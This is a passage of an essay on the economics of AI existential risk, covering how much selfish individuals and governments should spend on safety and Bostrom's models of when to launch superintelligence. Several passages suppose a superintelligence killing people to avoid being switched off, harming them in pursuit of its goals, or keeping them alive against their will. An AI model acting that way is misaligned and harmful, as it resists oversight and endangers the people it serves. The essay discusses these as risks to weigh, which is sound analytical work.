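Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile, because Jones chose a low figure for the danger. His equations use the danger and the value of life only as a product, so a danger ten times as large exactly cancels the correction. The corrected model therefore gives spending of 15.8% of GDP for a danger of 10%, and 8.3% for a danger of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Below about 2.4%, it gives zero unless spending reduces the danger more effectively than Jones assumed.

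In the corrected model, the decision depends much more on how dangerous AI is. Jones told Gilson (2026) that people should take large and meaningful action even if the risk is only 1%. That conclusion can still hold, but only if safety spending is more effective than in his baseline, with a year's GDP eliminating at least four-fifths of the removable danger instead of half.

### Why one person should pay nothing

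Jones calls his calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. The average person in the model stands for the whole population, so when this person spends a dollar, everyone else does too. The calculation is therefore about what selfish people would spend together, not whether one of them would give money away alone.

The danger depends on total spending, Nx. If all 330 million Americans each spend one more dollar, the total rises by $330 million. A person who spends the extra dollar alone raises the total by only $1, so they pay the same amount but get 1/330,000,000 of the added safety.

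A lone payer should therefore give something only if:

(ξ × T × W) / N > 1

Jones's ratio of 3 becomes about nine billionths. Someone who gave $1 million would get just under a penny's worth of safety for themselves, or about a tenth of that after the correction. On Jones's original figures, they would have to value their own life at more than $1 quadrillion for giving to make sense.

An individual gets even less safety for their money if other people are already paying. At Jones's spending level of 15.8%, the cheapest ways of making AI safer have been used up, so another dollar buys only a third as much safety as the first.

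The same selfish person can refuse to donate a dollar to safety work but support a one-dollar tax to fund it. Everyone else has to pay the tax too, so giving up a dollar gets that person $330 million worth of safety work instead of one dollar's worth.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, who put an American's risk of dying in a global catastrophe at about 1% over the next decade, used that estimate to ask whether the US government should pay for prevention. They considered a ten-year package with these main costs:

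- about $176 billion for preparing for pandemics, including better protective equipment and prototype vaccines
- about $122 billion for a network that monitors water and sewage for new diseases
- up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

This comes to about $320 billion, and they allowed for $400 billion. They assumed that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The benefit to Americans then follows in four steps:

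1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, discounting by 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

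The package is therefore worth more than it costs. Some of the benefit goes to people born during the decade, but Americans who are already alive get about 80% of the years of life saved. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

If the cost were split equally, each American would pay about $1,210, and the average American alive today would get safety worth about $1,570, so a selfish person should want the government to go ahead. But if that person donated $1,210 and nobody else paid, they would get safety worth about a two-thousandth of a cent.

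Self-interest gives this person a reason to vote for the tax if they are already at the polling station, but hardly any reason to make the trip. If one vote had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the outcome, voting would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent to them.

An equal tax would also cost many poorer people more than the extra safety is worth to them. Someone with a quarter of the average income might value that safety at only $390. A tax proportional to income would cost them about $300 and leave them better off.

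The $10 billion for AI in the package would be worth spending, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 15 in a million. According to the logarithmic model of AI safety careers, one extra person joining a field of 1,400 lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by 12 in a million. That model probably overstates the effect, but $10 billion would pay for thousands of extra people for several years.

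### A policy that voters could accept

Shulman and Thornley were partly arguing with longtermists. They think policies based on longtermists' appeal to future generations would require too much sacrifice from voters. If losing all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice would be worth making to reduce the risk slightly. A government that believed this might cut pensions to build underground colonies and pay scientists to abandon their research, and voters would remove it at the next election.

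A policy based on cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this problem, because it starts from what people would pay for their own safety. It rarely requires them to give up much more than they get back. The method is also familiar to US agencies, which have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since Ronald Reagan was president.

Shulman and Thornley also think this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because both policies would include the best measures and each further measure reduces the risk by less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the other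 would remove only a further quarter of a point.

A selfish public would not pay for everything longtermists want. It would have little reason to build refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, since hardly anyone alive today would get a place. Shulman and Thornley would let governments also count what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, refuges could receive $1.65 billion a year.

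Shulman and Thornley show that voters could accept such a policy, but not that voters will demand it. They admit that although many people would benefit from a safer world, "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest". Politicians have little to gain from preventing a disaster that voters don't expect. Someone therefore has to campaign for the tax at some personal sacrifice, and Shulman and Thornley expect people who care about others to do it.

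### Nobody knows what the money would buy

The weakest number in both calculations is the effect of the spending. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points by imagining a thousand versions of the world, all consistent with what we know today, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This claim is modest but still a guess. On their cautious figures, the package is not worthwhile for Americans alive today if the effect is below about 0.08 points.

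They have two good replies. Their own best guess is 0.5 points, and with that figure and a less cautious value of life and discount rate, the benefits would be 20 times the cost. The pandemic measures, which make up most of the package, would also be worth funding just to make another Covid less likely. Covid cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures would cost. But the second reply doesn't support spending on AI.

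Jones has less to support his assumption. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks next to Jones's figure of 0.01 for the effect of 1% more spending. He also doubted that AI safety could be separated from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the danger would change how companies build AI, so any benefits of AI they delay or prevent should be counted along with the money spent.

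The economist Joshua Gans went further. He thinks the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, there may be nothing useful to buy with $100 billion.

Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an alternative in which a regulator makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research, so the company's own progress doesn't slow down. In the model, this lowers a 25% risk to 14% and a 75% risk to 51%. Rules that also slowed progress lowered the risk by at most one percentage point more. The model assumes that computing power can produce useful safety research, so it can't prove Gans wrong, but it does show that safety spending need not slow progress.

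Lashkari suggested that people might also dislike not knowing the odds. A cautious person could then choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. Whether that means spending more depends on which assumptions are worst. They should spend more if the worst case is a large danger that money can reduce, but keep their money if spending wouldn't reduce it.

Gans also doubts that the danger is large. He thinks a superintelligence would kill us only if it thought we threatened its existence, and that we won't threaten something that makes us so much money. But AI companies regularly replace their models, so a particular system could have reason to fear being switched off even if AI in general were very valuable. A superintelligence might also harm people because they were in the way of something it wanted. Gans's argument is a reason to lower the estimate of the danger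 a little, which would matter most to someone whose estimate was already close to 2.4%, the level at which the corrected model gives zero.

### Pricing the deaths of everyone

Both calculations use the value of a statistical life, but multiplying a risk by that value becomes unreliable when the risk is as large as 1%. Jones's model accounts for this, which is why the right side of his equation falls as spending rises. Shulman and Thornley don't need this adjustment because their package changes each person's risk by only about 1 in 2,000.

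Chevalier and Lashkari also object that human extinction may not be equivalent to eight billion separate deaths. For most people it is probably worse, but a narrowly selfish person loses their own life either way, so the ordinary value is right for them.

People's behaviour, however, suggests a much lower value. Chevalier studied US spending on protection from asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. She assumed the spending had halved the danger and so lowered each American's risk of death by 12 in a million over ten years. That would save about 4,000 lives on average for roughly $3 billion, or $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones used for a life ten years from now.

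If $0.75 million were the true value, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only about $70 billion on their cautious figures. But low spending doesn't prove that people care so little about their lives. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests that the public may find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on such unlikely events. Judging this is even harder for AI, where experts disagree about the size of the danger.

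Lashkari's comparison with climate change suggests the opposite. The US spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting or preventing climate change, although most of the benefit goes to other countries. Voters can evidently accept spending close to what Jones suggests for AI on a shared global danger. But some of that money also brings them cleaner air and cheaper electricity, so they aren't paying only for a safer climate.

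### Several dangers and one budget

Jones considers AI risk almost entirely on its own. If preventing nuclear war and preventing pandemics each justified spending 15.8% of GDP as well, people would have to give up nearly half their income. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed why governments can't judge such large projects one at a time.

In one example, two disasters will each halve people's consumption at some future date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. People would pay up to 40% to prevent one of them, so preventing either looks worthwhile on its own. But anyone who has already given up 35% would find a further cut more painful. They would give up at most a third of what they have left to prevent the second disaster, which is less than the 35% it costs. Preventing only one is therefore best, though preventing both is still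 better than preventing neither.

The most urgent project isn't always the one to choose, either. In another of their examples, preventing one of three disasters has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the other two.

This is a serious problem for Jones's larger figures, but not for Shulman and Thornley's package, which already covers three threats and costs $40 billion a year, or about 0.13% of GDP. Martin and Pindyck themselves say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for projects that are small compared with the economy.

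### Free riding between countries

Taxes can stop Americans from free riding on each other, but there is no world government to tax every country. Chevalier expects this to be a serious obstacle. If the US makes AI safer, people in other countries will be safer too, whether or not they helped pay.

Large countries can still have good reason to act alone. Shulman and Thornley's package is worth $646 billion to the US and costs $400 billion, so the US should pay for it even if nobody else does. A country that is equally rich per person but has a fortieth of the population would value the package at about $16 billion, so it should never buy the package by itself. If it expects the US to pay anyway, it has no selfish reason to contribute.

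Asteroid defence has worked roughly like this. NASA and the European Space Agency account for nearly all the world's spending on it, and Europe spends about half as much per person as the US.

Some measures are too expensive for any one country. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The project would not be worthwhile for the US to fund alone, but it would be if other countries paid enough of the cost. Each country would still prefer the others to pay more.

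The problem is worse for limits on AI development than for research. Everyone can use the results of American safety research, even if other countries contribute nothing to it. But if the US slows its companies down, other countries might speed theirs up to take the profits. Chevalier thinks this could undo some of the benefit, and that poorer countries would be especially tempted because they have more to gain from faster growth. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that several people in the industry think the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

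Jones suggested to Gilson that countries might control advanced AI through international agreements, as they have with nuclear weapons. He thought this could be difficult because only a few governments have nuclear weapons, while billions of people could have access to powerful AI. He has also suggested a domestic tax on the chips used for AI, with the money spent on safety research. The tax would make companies pay for some of the danger they create, though a country acting alone might drive some of them abroad.

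### What people actually spend

Donors gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to figures in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, which may count some grants twice. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* guesses that in 2025 the leading AI companies spent another $400–700 million on safety and governments spent $100–200 million. These very rough figures add up to between $1 billion and $1.5 billion for 2025.

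The table compares these sums with the recommendations. The $100 billion figure comes from slides in which Jones said that spending a third of 1% of GDP was straightforward to justify. The last row shows what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on data centres and other equipment, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, 15.8% of US GDP | $4.9 trillion |
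| Jones's minimum, 1% of US GDP | $310 billion |
| The amount in Jones's slides | $100 billion |
| Jones's simple estimate, corrected | $55 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole package | $40 billion |
| The AI part of that package | up to $1 billion |
| Donations to AI safety, 2025 | $0.55 billion |
| Donations to AI safety, expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2025 | $376 billion |

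By Jones's standards, the world is spending far too little. Even the corrected version of his simple estimate is about 40 times what the world spent in 2025. But the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package was at most $1 billion a year, and the world now spends more than that, up from less than $100 million when they were writing. They chose a sum that would pass a cautious test, not the most that would be worth spending, so exceeding it doesn't show that the world is spending enough.

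Most of the growth has come from donors, although self-interest gives them almost no reason to pay. If donations to AI safety reduced risk as much per dollar as Shulman and Thornley's package does on average, a $400 million gift would lower the donor's own risk of death by about half a micromort. Even someone with an income of $1 billion a year should pay less than $100,000 for that. Governments could act on behalf of selfish citizens, but they have done much less than donors. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up spending on asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risks.

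Donations may soon grow much larger. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that donors hold about $370 billion and could give away $37–100 billion a year, though only part of this would go to AI safety. Much of the money depends on the success of AI companies. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of funding was on hold until two of these companies went public. Anthropic has since done so.

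So a fall in the value of AI companies could also cut the budget for making AI safe. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent thought the chance was at least 10%. Another thought such a loss might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

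## When self-interest favours building AI sooner

If superintelligence could cure ageing, someone who died a year before it arrived would lose far more than a year of life. A person who cares only about staying alive might therefore want AI soon, even though it could kill them.

Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case that self-interest favours building AI sooner, which surprised people who knew him for his warnings about existential risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill them. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day from causes unrelated to AI.

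Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, so he asks what is best for everyone alive today, not for one selfish person. But his models calculate how many years of life a typical person stands to gain or lose, so a selfish person can put in their own numbers.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is 73 worldwide, and the median person is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who faced the same risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

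Suppose the choice is between launching superintelligence today, with a probability x that it kills everyone at once, and never launching it. Launching gives people a longer expected life if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. Even a 50% chance of death leaves an average of 700 years. The general formula is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the mortality hazard (the yearly chance of dying) without superintelligence, m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence did little about ageing, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were twice as good.

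In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter pointed to a footnote that lets x also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought almost anyone would find the second horrifying.

Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk was "acceptable", and that calling it that could be very misleading. The figure is only the level of risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy. The simple model leaves out fairness and the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their next one. This defence is reasonable, although his table of these limits is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

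### What a distant year is worth

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives the example of a 55-year-old who can have AGI today with a 50% chance of extinction, or in 70 years with a 1% chance. They would be 125 by then, so waiting effectively means living out an ordinary lifespan without AGI. If they would otherwise live for another 30 years, choosing AGI today raises their expected remaining years from 30 to 700.

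But most people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. If each year of life is worth 3% less to the 55-year-old than the year before, a life of 1,400 expected years is worth only about 33 years at today's value, and a 50% chance of it is worth about 16. Thirty certain years are worth about 20, so this person should refuse the bet.

Bostrom uses the same 3% discount rate in several of his models. For someone with an average of 40 years left who must choose between launching now and never launching, this rate lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%, or to about 72% if life after the launch were twice as good. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on counting years that are centuries away as heavily as next year.

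People may also dislike the gamble itself. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even if they also got $10,000 for winning.

Jones had already found that longer lives can justify much larger risks than greater wealth can. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), considered an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. He calculated the highest risk worth taking at two levels of risk aversion:

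| What AI brings | Moderate risk aversion | Higher risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Extra money soon stops improving people's lives much, so even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk of death. In Jones's model, the value of extra years of life doesn't diminish in this way. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and at his 1% discount rate, the longer life alone would justify a 25% risk.

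Jones's calculation is for a government that weighs everyone's welfare, but a selfish person also has good reason to treat a cure for cancer and a lower risk from AI as the same kind of benefit, since both keep them alive. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports his worry that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person. In a simpler model, he found that people with very low risk aversion would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 50 times richer.

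Jones and Bostrom both assume that the danger from AI ends once a launch succeeds. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a risk that keeps growing as AI advances, and finds that the choice is close only for people with fairly low risk aversion. A small lasting danger matters a lot to someone who hopes to live for centuries. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year after a successful launch, people could expect to live about 93 more years instead of 1,400, and the 97% limit would fall to 57%.

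### Now or in five years

A more realistic choice is between launching soon and launching later. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if people launch it now, and a 10% chance if they spend five more years making it safe. Someone whose yearly chance of dying from other causes is h will survive the later launch with probability:

(1 − h)⁵ × 0.9

| Yearly chance of dying from other causes | Survives if launch is now | Survives if launch is in five years |
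|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 90% |
| 2.3% | 80% | 80% |
| 6% | 80% | 66% |

A healthy young adult should want to wait, but someone very old or ill should not. The break-even point is a yearly death rate of about 2.3%, roughly that of men aged about 70 and women in their mid-seventies in Britain and the United States. Because the rate rises during the five-year wait, the preference should switch a year or two before those ages.

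This comparison only makes sense if a successful launch brings a very long life. If superintelligence did nothing about ageing, launching early would give the person with a 6% hazard an extra risk of death and no extra years.

Bostrom's timing model extends the comparison to every possible launch date. The risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. On his assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

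p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Here λ is the rate at which safety improves, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, because someone who faced that hazard every year would live another 40 years on average. This gives a p* of 18.6%. People should wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and launch immediately if it is already below 18.6%.

The table gives his best waiting times for other cases. The 31-year figure corrects a misprint in the paper, which a reader noticed after recalculating the results.

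| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting rarely achieves enough to be worthwhile when safety improves very slowly, and people don't need to wait long when it improves very quickly. The longest waits occur when safety improves at a moderate rate or when the risk is extremely high.

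These waiting times also depend on discounting, how much better life would be after launch, and risk aversion. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, people should launch immediately, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. If they are also moderately risk-averse, they should wait about a year.

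### Young people can afford to wait longer

Bostrom's eight months is too short for most people, because his model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. That is about right for a man of 70, but real death rates are low in youth and rise steeply in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the people now alive.

Waiting is therefore much less harmful in the next few years than the model implies. If the death rate among people alive today rises to 1% as they get older, the best wait in the same case is nearly nine years. This correction doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on how long people can expect to live.

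The difference is even larger for a 23-year-old. His yearly chance of dying stays at about 0.2% or less until his mid-forties, so he should wait more than 20 years, until launching carries a risk of less than 2%. But he might reasonably be less patient. If he discounts the future by 3% a year and expects life after the launch to be twice as good, he should wait only about five years.

Bostrom agrees that the best date differs between people. He says people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. One commenter complained that he had still written the paper from the perspective of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. That is an exaggeration, but the 2.5% hazard does make the average person seem much closer to death than they are.

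### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before companies deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work. Progress would then slow as the easiest improvements ran out.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, after which progress is slow again. The best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years, lasting until the fast progress ends, if it is 50%.

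If people could also choose how quickly to develop AGI, the best plan for the 20% case would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan is dangerous if the pause never happens. Competition may force companies to deploy AGI immediately, which would leave people who supported faster development with a higher risk and without the fast safety progress of a pause.

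Safety tests let developers adjust the launch date as they learn more. Bostrom imagines developers who have AGI but don't know whether its risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time their work cuts the risk by a fifth, they run a test that gives some evidence of how dangerous the system is. They should launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones.

In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait before launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. People do better with tests in all eight scenarios, but only if the developers act on the results.

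*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a more hopeful estimate of what a short delay could do. In its model, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule up to a year late, using spare computing power for more safety work. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%.

At those odds, almost everyone should want the delay. Even someone with a 70% chance of dying of other causes during that year would have a 28% chance of surviving if the company waited, and 25% if it didn't. But Gan took the main numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than Gan assumes, a year's delay might reduce the risk very little.

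Pauses can also fail. Bostrom worries that development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or that computing power might build up during a pause and make later progress dangerously fast. A commenter objected that most of his examples describe badly designed pauses, which is a good reason to design them well. But a selfish person still has to consider how likely a real pause is to go wrong.

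The worst failure for someone who hopes to live for centuries would be a pause that never ended. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors. In the five-year example, waiting raises the young adult's chance of survival from 80% to 90%. That gain would disappear if the pause had about an 11% chance of becoming permanent.

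### Wanting AI soon and wanting it safe

The hope of a very long life also makes safety more valuable. Removing one percentage point of risk adds 0.4 years to the expected lifespan of someone with 40 years left, and 14 years to that of someone who would live for 1,400 years if AI went well. The second person can therefore consistently want AI to be both soon and safe, and the best safety measures for them are ones that cause no delay.

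When safety does require a delay, people who all want safer AI will still disagree about how long is too long. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 20%, reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 12 years to someone with a 0.1% yearly risk of death, provided that risk stays that low. For an older person with a 6% yearly risk of death, it is worth only about 11 weeks.

These preferences matter mainly because they affect which policies a person supports, since hardly anyone can single-handedly change when AGI arrives. They also don't always match a person's support for or opposition to AI companies. For example, Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slowing progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work and testing.

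### Who would get a cure, and when

A selfish person needs to know how likely a successful AGI is to give them a cure for ageing before they die. The 2023 simulation of someone born in 2001 assumed an 80% chance that surviving AGI would lead to a cure. The table assumes that a person who gets no cure in time lives out their remaining 40 years, and it gives the highest risk worth taking when the choice is between launching AGI now and never launching it.

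| Chance of getting the cure in time | Counting all years equally | Discounting by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 80% | 96% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Even a small chance of a cure can justify a large risk for someone who values all years equally, but someone who discounts the future needs a good chance of a cure. If that chance were only 10%, the person who discounts the future would refuse the 20% risk used in the examples above.

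A cure may well be slow. Bostrom himself expects that AI systems just short of AGI would take a long time to lower death rates, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and reach people around the world. He thinks superintelligence would speed up medicine enormously, but it might still need years of evidence about how treated people age. The people with the most reason to hurry are also the least likely to benefit from a slow cure. Few 75-year-olds will live to 95, so a cure that came 20 years after AGI would be too late for most of them.

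Another danger is that only the rich would get life-extending treatment, so a poor person shouldn't assume they would receive it just because it existed. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, a case one commenter raised, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom set aside most questions about who would benefit, though he accepted that citizens of the country that led AI development might gain more than others.

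The case for hurrying would also be much weaker if people could slow ageing without AGI. Bostrom agrees, arguing that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today.

Better medicine would help in the five-year example too. If it cut the older person's annual risk of death from 6% to 3%, their chance of surviving the later launch would rise from 66% to 77%, close to the 80% from launching now.

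Bostrom's critics complained that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, although he examined different rates of safety progress in detail. He replied that longevity research had so far made slow progress, and that brain preservation might already work but hardly anyone had signed up for it. His reply is a fair reason not to count on a breakthrough soon, but the missing estimate matters a lot to young people, who have decades in which one might come.

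### People who don't want to live for centuries

Some people wouldn't want 1,400 more years. One commenter argued that if most people wanted much longer lives, societies would prioritise extending life, which they don't. Another said that many people, religious or not, find the idea of biological immortality repellent.

If someone wants 60 more years and sees no value in living beyond that, the simple model gives a limit of 33% on the risk worth taking. If 40 years would satisfy them, superintelligence has to offer a better life to be worth any risk. Improving those years by a tenth would justify a risk of at most 9%.

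Bostrom discusses a similar view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. He suspects people find this plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

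The patients' answers are good evidence that very old people can still want more time, even when they are ill, but weak evidence about whether people would want to live for 1,000 years, since nobody has done so. A selfish person doesn't need to decide that now if they could stop the treatment later, but they do need to avoid accepting a large risk for years they may not want.

### Outcomes worse than death

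Bostrom's models treat death as the worst result. A commenter objected that AI might instead let a few powerful people control everyone else for ever, and that some of them might be cruel. Someone replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did every job better than humans. The commenter answered that powerful people often want to dominate others for its own sake.

A small chance of a miserable future can outweigh a large chance of a good one if the misery would be bad enough. Suppose an AI launch has a 75% chance of giving someone 1,400 good years, a 20% chance of killing them and a 5% chance of giving them 1,400 years of misery. If they would otherwise live 40 ordinary years, the launch is not worthwhile for them when a year of misery is more than about 14 times as bad as a good year is good.

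The online post about the 55-year-old suggested that a selfish person might expect to notice such a future coming and die before it arrived. That is a poor safeguard, because people might not recognise the danger in time, and an AI able to cure every disease might also be able to keep them alive against their will. The possibility of such a future is another reason to want AI to be safe, but it favours waiting only if the extra time makes that future less likely.

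### Children and parents

Many people look beyond narrow self-interest and would reject a gamble that is good for them but bad for their children. Caring about family can change the answer even for someone old. In the five-year example, suppose a grandmother has a 6% hazard and her grandchild has a 0.1% hazard. Waiting lowers her chance of survival by 14 percentage points and raises the child's by nearly 10. If she values each grandchild's life as much as her own, she should still want the early launch if she has one grandchild, but should want to wait if she has two.

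Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out across society, because grandparents may want a delay for the sake of the young, while young people may want to hurry for their parents and grandparents. This is plausible for society as a whole, but less useful to a particular person, who may have three children and no living parents.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people can also partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but that extinction would take away this comfort.

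Caring even slightly about later generations can justify a much later launch. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a 20% risk that fell by 10% a year, their preferred launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. They could still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they launched at the best time for themselves.

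### The argument over acceleration

*Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström has written about AI risk for years, and Bostrom has strongly influenced his views. At 58, Häggström is about the age of the person with the coin flip, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people want. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and expects them to think the question was crazy. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

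*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But we can't infer from this how they would answer if a delay meant giving up a real chance of a much longer life.

Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum that it was worth working through the implications of the person-affecting view because it might form part of a more complete moral view. He said he wasn't presenting it as the correct one. He added that an analysis of the risks and benefits could inform people's choices, whoever ought to make the final decision.

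A purely selfish person wouldn't care about future generations or about getting other people's permission, so objections on those grounds wouldn't change their calculation. They might still have a selfish reason to want the decision put to a vote. If the people who control AI are older or more willing to take risks than they are, a vote might be their only protection against a risk they would refuse to take.

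Some people defend acceleration much more strongly than Bostrom does. One commenter argued that a pause would delay medical progress and so seriously harm billions of living people, including the parents and other relatives of those calling for the pause. He rejected any moral view in which people alive today hardly matter because so many more could exist in the future. He admitted that his case for acceleration depended largely on the risk from AI being low.

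Another commenter replied that delaying a cure withholds a benefit but doesn't harm anyone, because the disease causes the deaths. The defender compared a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. The distinction between withholding a benefit and causing harm may matter for assigning blame, but it doesn't matter to a selfish patient, who dies in both cases.

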